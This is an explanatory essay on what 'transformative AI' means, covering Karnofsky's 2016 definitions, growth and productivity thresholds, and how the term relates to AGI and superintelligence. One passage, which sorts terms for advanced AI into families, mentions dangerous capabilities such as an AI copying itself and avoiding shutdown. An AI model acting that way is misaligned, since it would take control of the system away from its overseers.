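# Transformative AI: what the term means, what such systems would need to do, and how safety researchers use it

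## What "transformative AI" was coined to mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), introduced the term in May 2016 to explain which future AI systems the organisation was most concerned with. Whether a system qualifies depends on its effect on the world, not on how clever it is or how closely it resembles a human mind.

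### Karnofsky's two definitions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a rough definition of transformative AI and a detailed one. Under the rough definition, AI is transformative if it sets off a change in society "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The agricultural revolution was the move from foraging to farming, which began some ten thousand years ago. Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830. Karnofsky chose these two because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He also thought that new technologies and ideas produced by applied human intelligence had largely driven both, so machines that supply more intelligence might plausibly drive another.

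The rough definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer one. On this version AI is transformative if it meets at least one of the following conditions:

- It can do all the necessary work of human scientists, with no human help, in developing some other technology (or set of technologies) that people eventually come to regard as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
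- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages, or both.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, in the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre.

The condition about scientists concerns what AI could do alone, however the work is actually divided. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside such systems, and that together they might make faster progress than the systems would alone. He stressed the unaided case to distinguish the systems he had in mind from the AI of 2016. The condition is also awkward to apply, because nobody can be sure that AI has met it until the resulting technology has changed the world and people have agreed on what caused the change.

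The condition about jobs is easier to check in advance. Karnofsky tied it to the work of 2016, so it stays the same even if people displaced by machines find new things to do. Whether a system meets it can depend on whether one counts jobs or wages, because a surgeon in a rich country counts the same as a farm labourer in a poor one by jobs, but far more by wages. Software that could do most well-paid office work but could not handle physical objects might therefore meet the condition only if wages are counted. In a footnote to the post on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky granted that even a machine far more intelligent than people could miss this condition if it were more expensive than the workers it would replace. He considered this a minor discrepancy, since computing has generally become cheaper fairly quickly.

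Surveillance and weapons needed a separate condition because AI itself is the transformative technology in those cases, whereas an AI scientist would be the means of inventing one. Karnofsky's examples of what might be invented included very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and biology advanced enough to modify the human body and brain. For cases where AI itself is the technology, he imagined systems that sharply reduce the labour needed to interpret large amounts of surveillance data. He wrote that whether this would count as transformative would depend on how it played out.

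Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose AI systems could do most of the jobs of 2016 at about the same cost as human workers, but governments banned them from nearly all workplaces. The systems would satisfy the detailed definition but not the rough one, because no transition would follow. Or suppose AI could never work alone but made human researchers in every field several times more productive, and the resulting inventions transformed the economy. That would fit the rough definition but might meet none of the detailed conditions. Karnofsky thought anything that satisfied the detailed definition would quite likely satisfy the rough one too. He offered the detailed version mainly to help later readers judge whether transformative AI had arrived.

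### Why he defined AI by its effect

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI came mainly from his position as a funder. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, where importance meant how many people something affects and how deeply. The organisation also practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes, so it was natural to ask how large an effect any cause could have. In US policy, the largest effects it had considered were reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky thought the fair comparison was with the largest changes in history, and he built that comparison into the definition.

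Karnofsky thought self-driving cars, better automated surveillance, robots in war and policing, and ordinary automation could be very important even if none of them was transformative. But he thought the cause was important to the organisation mostly because of the possibility of transformative AI, which he gave at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

Defining AI by its effect also let him set aside disputes that had no bearing on its impact. A funder worried about the consequences of AI can mostly leave open whether a machine could have consciousness or emotions like a person's. A system might also lack many abilities that every adult has and still change the world through a few in which it exceeds people. This makes the term looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

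Karnofsky also wanted to leave room for many routes. AI might outperform people in a wide range of jobs. It might instead read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, or speed up one or two crucial sciences while remaining poor at everything else. This variety mattered to his forecast because some routes did not require engineers to reproduce most of what a human brain does.

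A drawback of this approach is that whether a system counts as transformative depends partly on things outside the system. Under the rough definition, if two identical systems were released into societies with different laws, one could be transformative and the other not. An engineer can't tell whether a system is transformative by testing it in a laboratory, which is presumably part of why the detailed definition relies so much on what AI is able to do.

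### What kind of machine

Most discussion of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's own, concerns machine learning, although he did not tie the term to any method of building AI. In conventional programming, people write out the steps a computer follows. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers supplied explicit rules for scoring a position, such as nine points for capturing the opponent's queen. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess largely by playing against itself, at first with random moves. After each game, an automatic procedure slightly strengthened or weakened the connections in an artificial neural network (a large web of simple numerical units) so that the network got better at predicting which side would win from a given position. After a very large number of games, AlphaZero could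 choose strong moves.

That process of adjustment is training, and the resulting program is a machine-learning model. A language model is one that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This alone gives it considerable ability to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Developers then usually train it further to make it more useful and better behaved. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the two stages as pre-training and post-training.

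*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. It defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. Karnofsky does not mention agents in his definitions, but two of his detailed conditions require AI to work unaided, and it is difficult to see how a system could do all of a scientist's work unaided without being something like an agent.

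### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the rough definition took it to mean something much smaller than the organisation intended. He attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had published a book under that title in January 2016, and the press release, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (World Economic Forum, 2016), opened with mobile supercomputing, intelligent robots and self-driving cars. Someone with those examples in mind could reasonably conclude that transformative AI was already close to being sold to consumers.

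Muehlhauser replied with a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The data came from his earlier study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which he published as a personal project and not as the organisation's position.

| Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Roughly 25 to 30 years | About 36 years above the earlier peak by 2000 |
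| GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars | 90 to 200 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Steep fall |
| Energy captured per person, as food, fuel and raw materials | Very slow rise | Steep rise |
| War-making capacity, as scored by the historian Ian Morris | Small changes by later standards | Steep rise |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Below 1% | Steep rise |

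Muehlhauser included war-making capacity in a list of otherwise good things as a stand-in for technological power in general. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

On these measures, nothing else in recorded history had a comparable effect. The Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population by Muehlhauser's estimate, but it left no lasting mark on the long-run trends. The Scientific Revolution and the two world wars don't stand out on the chart either. Muehlhauser cited an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, less than a tenth of the worldwide gain since the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition also includes transitions that make the world worse, but Muehlhauser could find no catastrophe in recorded history large enough to count as one.

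The most familiar of the six measures is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly percentage increase in that value, usually adjusted for inflation. World GDP per person grew by about 1.6% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century and about 2.3% a year in the twentieth, based on the economist Bradford DeLong's figures in the table. At 2.3% a year, GDP per person doubles roughly every thirty years. From ancient times until 1800, it had stayed within the same narrow range.

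Economists estimate how much economic growth comes from extra workers and extra capital, such as machines and buildings. They attribute the rest to growth in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which is the usual measure of technical progress. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3% in a year and labour grows by 1%. If capital has a weight of one third and labour two thirds, the added inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth and productivity for the other 1.3. AI could raise output by acting as additional labour, or by speeding up the discovery of better methods and so raising productivity.

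Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a weaker claim than calling it transformative in Karnofsky's sense. A general-purpose technology spreads to many uses and sets off further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Electricity was central to the second industrial revolution, but Muehlhauser counted the second and third industrial revolutions among events much smaller than the first.

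The chart makes that last judgement look more certain than it is. By DeLong's figures, more than nine-tenths of the rise in GDP per person up to 2000 came after 1900, when electricity, the car and the computer were spreading. The data show one long climb, but not how much of it came from the first industrial revolution and how much from its successors. Muehlhauser said he had only assumed, for convenience, that the industrial revolution caused the change, and called the assumption "quite plausibly wrong". He also found no usable long-run data on happiness or the strength of social ties, and the agricultural revolution mostly came too early to appear in the data. Still, the chart serves his purpose, because the climb, whatever caused it, was a far larger change than the arrival of self-driving cars.

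Muehlhauser also suggested that developments within a few decades might more or less lock in the full effects of AI, though he did not necessarily expect those effects to appear in that time. He compared this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. A date for transformative AI may therefore refer to the arrival of systems that make the change unavoidable, and the change itself could come much later.

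### How the meaning has loosened

Others took up the term fairly quickly. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, notes that the Center for the Governance of AI reused Karnofsky's rough definition in 2018. The entry keeps his emphasis on effects, including those on the world economy, state power and international security.

Karnofsky's wording later became broader. In the 2021 essay he described transformative AI as powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and added the emergence of humans to the list of earlier transformative events. In an October 2024 introduction to a collection of their writings, Open Philanthropy staff described transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. That description brings back the comparison with human ability that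 the 2016 post had deliberately left out.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals* on global health uses the term without formally defining it and instead describes a range of possible futures. In one, AI compresses many decades of biomedical progress into a few years. In another, it drives explosive economic growth. Both would probably satisfy the 2016 definition. In a third, AI takes over call-centre work and outsourced programming, closing off a path that poorer countries have used to grow richer. This could greatly harm those countries, but it might still fall well short of an industrial revolution.

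## How large a change counts: levels and numerical thresholds

Whether the loss of call-centre and programming work in poorer countries would fall short of an industrial revolution depends on how large a change must be to count as one. Karnofsky's rough definition gives no figure for size and doesn't specify a speed, so a change as large as the industrial revolution would qualify even if it took two centuries. Most people who now compare AI to the industrial revolution expect AI to bring change faster. In 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter organised by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. As AP reported, they wrote that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The lab had already described the subject of its *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) as economic change comparable to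 the industrial revolution, with far greater speed and scope.

Other early definitions were no more exact. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four early definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, had written of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without indicating how radical. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had included the enormous range of AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The other two definitions, one of them Karnofsky's, mention the industrial revolution, but neither explains what would make a change comparable to it.

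### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked for a common feature among technologies that had transformed societies in the past, and settled on practically irreversible change. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. For example, eliminating electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers think about war with one another.

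Irreversibility can't be enough on its own. One of their examples of a technology that has become locked in is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and now commonly thought to be a poor arrangement of keys. It is very unlikely to change, yet hardly anyone would say it transformed society. They therefore added two dimensions on which irreversible changes differ: breadth, or how many aspects of life a change affects, and extremity, or how large it is relative to its time. This gave them three levels:

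- Narrowly transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society. The analogues are general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a key sign would be a pervasive rise in productivity.
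- Radically transformative AI meets the criteria for transformative AI and could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, "transformative AI", is well below Karnofsky's bar. It includes changes on the scale of electricity, which Muehlhauser had placed far below the industrial revolution. Their term for what Karnofsky called transformative AI is "radically transformative AI". Two people could therefore agree on everything AI will do over the next thirty years and still disagree about whether to call it transformative.

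Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included a level below the industrial revolution because many people believed that radically transformative AI was centuries away or impossible. They thought a less extreme category would let more of these people join a discussion of AI's larger effects. But "transformative" now covers both levels, and the two meanings are easy to mix. For example, The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* accepts that AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was, by raising productivity and changing habits, but considers an acceleration of economic growth very hard to achieve.

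All three levels concern an AI technology's potential, because nobody can be sure in advance how a system will affect society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology might be enough to reach the narrow level. They also warned that the levels need not arrive in order. Nuclear weapons didn't lead directly to a broader transformation, and a sudden advance in AI might have radical effects without any smaller ones to warn of them.

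### Definitions with a number in them

Other researchers used a numerical threshold instead of a historical comparison. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at AI conferences and defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. They noted that researchers had not agreed on a threshold.

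Without using the term, their questionnaire asked when AI systems could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are "currently paid to do", at least as well as a typical human. A job is made up of many tasks, so AI might be able to do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyers. A system could also be able to do a task before anyone uses it for that task. The answers are therefore estimates of when AI will have these abilities, which could be some time before it meets the definition.

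Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set a numerical threshold in her 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her qualitative definition, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives it, was close to Karnofsky's, but she took it to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), a podcast interview, she explained that the world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

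Cotra's threshold is partly hypothetical. The draft report assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable. In the interview, she described a model that, if dropped into the world of that time, would double the economy within a couple of years, with growth continuing to accelerate. A government ban would therefore not stop a system from qualifying, which is also true under Karnofsky's detailed definition.

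According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define transformative AI in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical averages. They suggest this could happen through radically new goods or production processes, a great abundance of cognitive labour, or new kinds of economic organisation. The minimum is unclear, since growth at four times the average meets the lower end of the range but not the upper end.

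The most demanding definition comes from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). It defines transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, which would fully automate human labour if people put it to use. The paper then gives Karnofsky's rough definition as though the two were equivalent. They differ because machines that did four-fifths of all work could easily meet Karnofsky's definition, by bringing about another industrial revolution, without meeting the first.

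| Source | Quantity | Threshold | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2016), condition about jobs | Work done in 2016 | Most full-time jobs, or more than half of wages | Ability |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) | Economically useful work | At least half | Effect in the definition, ability in the survey questions |
| Cotra (2020) | Growth of world output | About ten times the current rate | Effect, assuming wide use |
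| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) | Growth of total factor productivity | At least three to five times historical averages | Effect |
| Growiec and colleagues (2026) | Economically valuable tasks | Every task, done better than by humans | Ability |

### What the growth rates amount to

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the size of the economy within a decade. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g*, written as a decimal, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

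| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 8% | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Cotra's threshold, an economy that doubles every two and a half years, means growth of about 32% a year, which makes the economy 16 times larger in a decade. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives Cotra's threshold as roughly 20–30% a year. At 20%, the economy would be only about six times larger after a decade. Both versions are fair readings of "ten times faster", because the result depends on the starting rate. Davidson puts world growth at about 3% a year and the growth of output per person in the richest countries at about 2%.

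If AI caused the world economy to grow by 8% a year for ten years, output would more than double. The same increase would take 26 years at 3% a year. Some countries have grown by 8% a year while catching up with richer ones, but the world as a whole has never sustained that rate for a decade. Growth of 8% would still clearly miss Cotra's threshold, because it is less than three times the current rate.

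Whether the economy would meet the productivity threshold depends on the source of its growth. Suppose capital grows by 8% a year, the same rate as output, and labour grows by 1%. With the weights from the earlier example (one third for capital and two thirds for labour), the added inputs account for about 3.3 percentage points of growth, leaving 4.7 for productivity. If the historical average for productivity growth is 1%, the economy meets the threefold threshold but narrowly misses the fivefold one.

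But suppose AI drives enormous investment in data centres and robots, so that capital grows by 14% a year and its weight rises to one half. Capital then accounts for 7 points of growth and labour for half a point, leaving only half a point for productivity. The economy would grow just as fast but fail the test. This is plausible. Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income going to physical capital, including computing hardware and robots, to rise towards 100% once machines can do everything. Davidson's survey of growth models found that they typically predict explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, if capital can substitute very effectively for labour, because the extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output. AI could therefore transform an economy while measured productivity grew at an ordinary pace.

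Growth figures are an even worse guide to how much work AI has taken over. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks and AI takes over exactly half the work at negligible cost. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get twice as much labour and output doubles. If the doubling took ten years, it would add about 7% a year to growth, close to the 8% in the example. If it took thirty years, it would add only 2.3% a year, so AI could do half of all present work without growth coming near Cotra's threshold.

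The version about every task is harder to judge because Growiec and colleagues define it by what the machines can do, and a society might not use them. If it did, growth of 8% would be surprisingly low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same definition, suggests that growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year.

An economy growing at 8% would probably count as transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, provided the change was broad and practically irreversible. Whether it was radically transformative would depend on how long the growth lasted. If growth returned to 3% after a decade, world output would be about 16 years ahead of where steady 3% growth would have put it. If growth stayed at 8% for thirty years, output would rise tenfold. On DeLong's figures, GDP per person rose by about that much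 over the twentieth century, though population growth would make the rise per person in this scenario somewhat smaller.

Serious projections fall in this range. The research organisation RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that an economy that embraced AI agents could grow, on average, 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools. If the slower economy grew 3% a year, the faster one would grow nearly 7%. Most people would find that extraordinary, but it would fall far short of Cotra's threshold.

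### Testing the thresholds on the past

A threshold meant to capture changes like the industrial revolution should presumably exclude electricity, and the growth thresholds do. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, roughly the increase that followed the arrival of the electric motor and the personal computer. That would roughly double the 1.4% average the paper gives for the United States. Labour productivity isn't the same as total factor productivity, but a doubling is still smaller than a three- to fivefold rise, and much smaller than a tenfold one.

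Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. They fall below every economic threshold because they had little effect on growth and automated almost nothing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place them at the narrow level because they mainly changed warfare and international relations. But a large nuclear war would be an extreme change by any measure of human well-being, and a minimum growth rate cannot identify a technology whose main effect would be to destroy output.

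The three levels have a related weakness. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone focus on cases where breadth and extremity rise together, and an AI technology must be broad to count as radical. A weapon that might end civilisation could therefore be classed at the lowest level until someone used it. They acknowledge that autonomous weapons or surveillance could have much wider effects than their scheme suggests, for example by making authoritarian rule very hard to overturn. Karnofsky's detailed definition handles such cases better because one of its conditions covers surveillance and weapons and does not depend on growth.

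In 1820, the industrial revolution would not have met a threshold of even 3% annual growth in the world economy. According to *Eureka all day long*, an article on AI and growth, world growth quintupled between 1700 and 1820, but only to 0.5% a year. At that rate an economy takes about 139 years to double. Growth reached 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8% in the twentieth.

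Multiples of the earlier growth rate reflect the size of the industrial revolution better than absolute rates do, but they depend on how fast the economy grew before anyone measured it. The article's figures imply growth of about 0.1% a year before the acceleration. In the series that Davidson uses, world growth had already passed 0.3% in 1400, so the rise to 0.5% would be less than a doubling. I would not put much weight on any single multiple taken from data this old.

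Davidson's series does, however, suggest why someone might choose a factor of ten. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A rise to 30% would be another tenfold step. On this reading, reaching Cotra's threshold would multiply growth by as much as the industrial revolution did, although the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about five centuries.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, described the industrial revolution as a phase transition after which "the old parameters no longer hold". If he is right, the speed of growth in the early decades mattered less than the fact that growth kept going and eventually accelerated. None of the numerical definitions in the table requires the change to last for a minimum time.

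### Task lists and the limits of GDP

One objection to thresholds based on a share of tasks is that the result depends on which year's tasks are counted. In 1800 most people worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of the ploughing, threshing, spinning and hauling that they did. Machines therefore passed the halfway mark for the tasks of 1800 long ago, without AI.

An obvious reply is to fix the list of jobs or tasks at a particular date. Karnofsky used the jobs of 2016, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues implicitly used the tasks of 2018 by asking that year about current tasks. This makes the question answerable, but the list becomes less relevant as it ages. By the time machines can do most of the work of 2016, people may have moved to other work, as farm labourers did, and employment may look fairly normal.

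Fixing the list of tasks at one date seems better than updating it every year, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of unemployment. Once machines take over a task completely, people stop being paid to do it, and it drops off an updated list. The remaining work is mostly what machines can't yet do, or can't do cheaply, so the automated share could stay low however much AI was doing.

Even with the date fixed, the threshold depends on how tasks are weighted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined human tasks as all unique tasks that people are paid to do. Taken literally, this gives a rare specialist procedure the same weight as driving a lorry, which millions of people do. Weighting by hours or wages would give different answers. The threshold of Growiec and colleagues avoids this problem because a machine that can do everything passes under any weighting, but it is the highest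 threshold possible.

The other objection is that GDP misses much of what matters, partly for a technical reason. *GDP per capita in 2050* explains that real GDP mainly measures the goods that technology has changed least. Statisticians generally value past and present output at fairly recent prices, and by then the goods that have improved most are very cheap. The essay conservatively estimates that the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, but at recent prices they are worth about as much as the chip.

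Measured growth can depend heavily on which year's prices are used. Suppose an economy spends $99 on bread and $1 on transistors. Over some decades, bread output doubles at an unchanged price, while transistor output rises a millionfold and the price falls by the same factor. The economy has grown about ten-thousandfold at the old prices but has only about doubled at the new ones. Many statistical agencies now link comparisons between neighbouring years, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because a good that accounts for 1% of spending still has little influence on the total. AI could make thinking almost free and still have little effect on measured GDP if people went on spending most of their money on housing, food and care.

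GDP also doesn't measure who holds power or whether people are free and safe. An economy growing 1% a year, which is slow by modern standards, takes 150 years to become four and a half times larger. During that time, AI could still take over most important decisions or help a government make its rule permanent. Many people would call either outcome transformative, but a growth threshold would exclude both.

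Defenders of the growth threshold can reply that it was only meant to illustrate the size of the change. Cotra told Filan that she defined transformative AI by its impact for much the same reasons as Karnofsky. The exact figure also seems to have had little influence on her forecast. Epoch AI suggests that her estimates rested mainly on comparisons with the human brain, and that she would probably have made the same comparisons under a somewhat different definition. This is a reasonable defence of the number as a rough guide for planning, but the number is less useful for settling a bet, since a world growing at 8% a year under an AI-assisted dictatorship would count as transformed on Karnofsky's definition but not on Cotra's.

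## How it differs from general AI and superintelligence

A system can fit one of the terms "transformative AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" without fitting the others, though people often use them interchangeably. For example, an AI-assisted dictatorship could transform the world even if no one had built a machine that thinks as well as a person.

### Four families of terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four families:

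- Terms for what a system is, such as AGI, superintelligence and "strong AI" (a machine that really has a mind).
- Terms for how developers build it, such as "whole-brain emulation", a detailed computer simulation of a brain, and "seed AI", a program designed to keep improving itself.
- Terms for what it does to society, including transformative AI and general-purpose technology.
- Terms for critical and often dangerous things it can do, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, or giving its owner enough military superiority to dominate the world.

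Transformative AI is one of the terms that describe AI by its effects on society. According to the review, these terms are most useful to people who study those effects. Such researchers can set aside technical disputes, as Karnofsky did, and draw on historical evidence, as Muehlhauser did.

The review finds three drawbacks. People may not be able to tell that a system is transformative until it has spread through the economy, which is too late for a rule meant to apply before release. Most of the terms are also little known outside academic debate. Finally, a historical analogy can mislead. For example, someone who expects AI to repeat the industrial revolution might assume society will have a century to adjust.

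The difficulty of judging in advance whether a system will be transformative seems the most serious of these problems, because it follows from defining AI by its effect. The term's obscurity matters less than it did; for example, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of economists, held a conference on the economics of transformative AI in September 2025.

### What the neighbouring terms mean

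AGI has no agreed definition. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the term commonly refers to a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The briefing traces the term to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

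*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists about twenty definitions of AGI based on the tasks a system can perform. Some require human-level performance on "a wide range" of tasks, others on almost all tasks or on every one. A system that matched people on 60% of cognitive tasks might meet the loosest definition but would clearly fail the strictest. Definitions also differ in how well the system must perform. In its briefing, METR uses AGI to mean AI that performs at an expert level and can take over nearly all non-physical work, including difficult projects that last months, even though most people could not do most of that work themselves.

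In a 2023 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single cut-off. The levels range from "Emerging", for systems that roughly match unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", for systems that outperform every skilled human. They rated the chatbots of that time "Emerging".

Other definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The review files this under effects on society, although it describes an ability, since a machine could outperform people at work that nobody gives it. METR also cites a reported definition from Microsoft and OpenAI based on $100 billion in profits, and a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10%. A company with enough successful narrow products could pass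 the profit test. At 10% growth, the world economy would double about every seven years, far more slowly than under Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, so AI could produce the growth Nadella describes without being transformative by Cotra's definition.

On the strictest definition in the review, high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work, so a machine that could do any desk job but couldn't repair a pipe might be AGI but not high-level machine intelligence. The machine must also be cheaper than a person, which most definitions of AGI don't require. Without the cost condition, this definition is almost exactly what Growiec and colleagues call transformative AI. A looser definition requires only that machines perform as well as an average adult on the cognitive measures needed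 for economically relevant tasks.

The introductory website AISafety.info uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A chess program does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would reach Google DeepMind's highest level, but arguably not Bostrom's standard, because it would not *greatly* exceed people. The review also lists a definition of "machine superintelligence" that includes the potential for transformation, by adding the ability to bring about revolutionary economic and technological advances much faster than at present.

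Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term "powerful AI", which he described in 2024 as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* explains the phrase as millions of systems, each at least as capable as the most brilliant people at nearly every kind of thinking and 10 to 100 times as fast. Unlike the usual definitions of AGI, this specifies the number and speed of the systems. A million of them at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million brilliant people. Together, they could therefore far exceed human institutions even if none was much cleverer than the best scientist.

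Agrawal and colleagues gave this phrase to contributors to the NBER conference volume as one description of transformative AI, and asked them to assume the technology existed and work out what would follow. For that exercise, a description of the technology's abilities was more useful than a definition based on its effects. If transformative AI is by definition whatever multiplies productivity growth, an economist can't learn much by asking whether it would raise productivity. The same three economists had used a productivity threshold like this in their research agenda, so their works use the term in both senses.

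### Where the definitions come apart

The table applies three of these definitions to hypothetical cases. The general systems in it are assumed to do physical work as well, and the last column uses Karnofsky's rough definition.

| Case | AGI | High-level machine intelligence (strict) | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI limited to one science remakes the economy | No | No | Yes |
| Narrow surveillance systems entrench a government for generations | No | No | Possibly |
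| A developer withholds a cheap general system, or a government bans it | Yes | Yes | No, unless it has large effects anyway |
| A general system costs more than the workers it could replace | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A cheap general system is in wide use, but its effects take decades | Yes | Yes | Eventually |

An AI system that was better at chemistry than any chemist and useless at everything else would not be AGI. But if its discoveries made clean energy almost free, the result might rival the industrial revolution. AISafety.info summarises a broader argument by Karnofsky that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive effects, even if it didn't qualify as AGI.

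A single science might not be enough. The economist Ben Jones's chapter in the NBER volume examines what limits innovation when intelligence is plentiful. In Agrawal and colleagues' summary of it, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still slow progress, and AI that covers many tasks matters more than superintelligence at a few. Even a perfect chemist would have to wait for someone to build the factories. A machine that did *all* of a chemist's work would also have to read papers, plan experiments and deal with unexpected results, so it might be less narrow than the example supposes. The example shows that transformative AI need not be AGI, but it doesn't show that transformative AI is likely to arrive through a single science.

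Surveillance requires less generality. A government could combine face recognition, software that sorts private messages, and models that predict who will join a protest. None of these needs to handle any other task. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites arguments that existing systems may already be good enough at detailed, large-scale monitoring to contribute to the rise of "digital authoritarianism". If such systems made authoritarian rule almost impossible to end across much of the world, the change could be comparable to an industrial revolution, though only contributing to such rule would fall far short of that. Testing each model for general intelligence would give no warning of this change, because the cause would be a collection of ordinary programs and the police who acted on their results.

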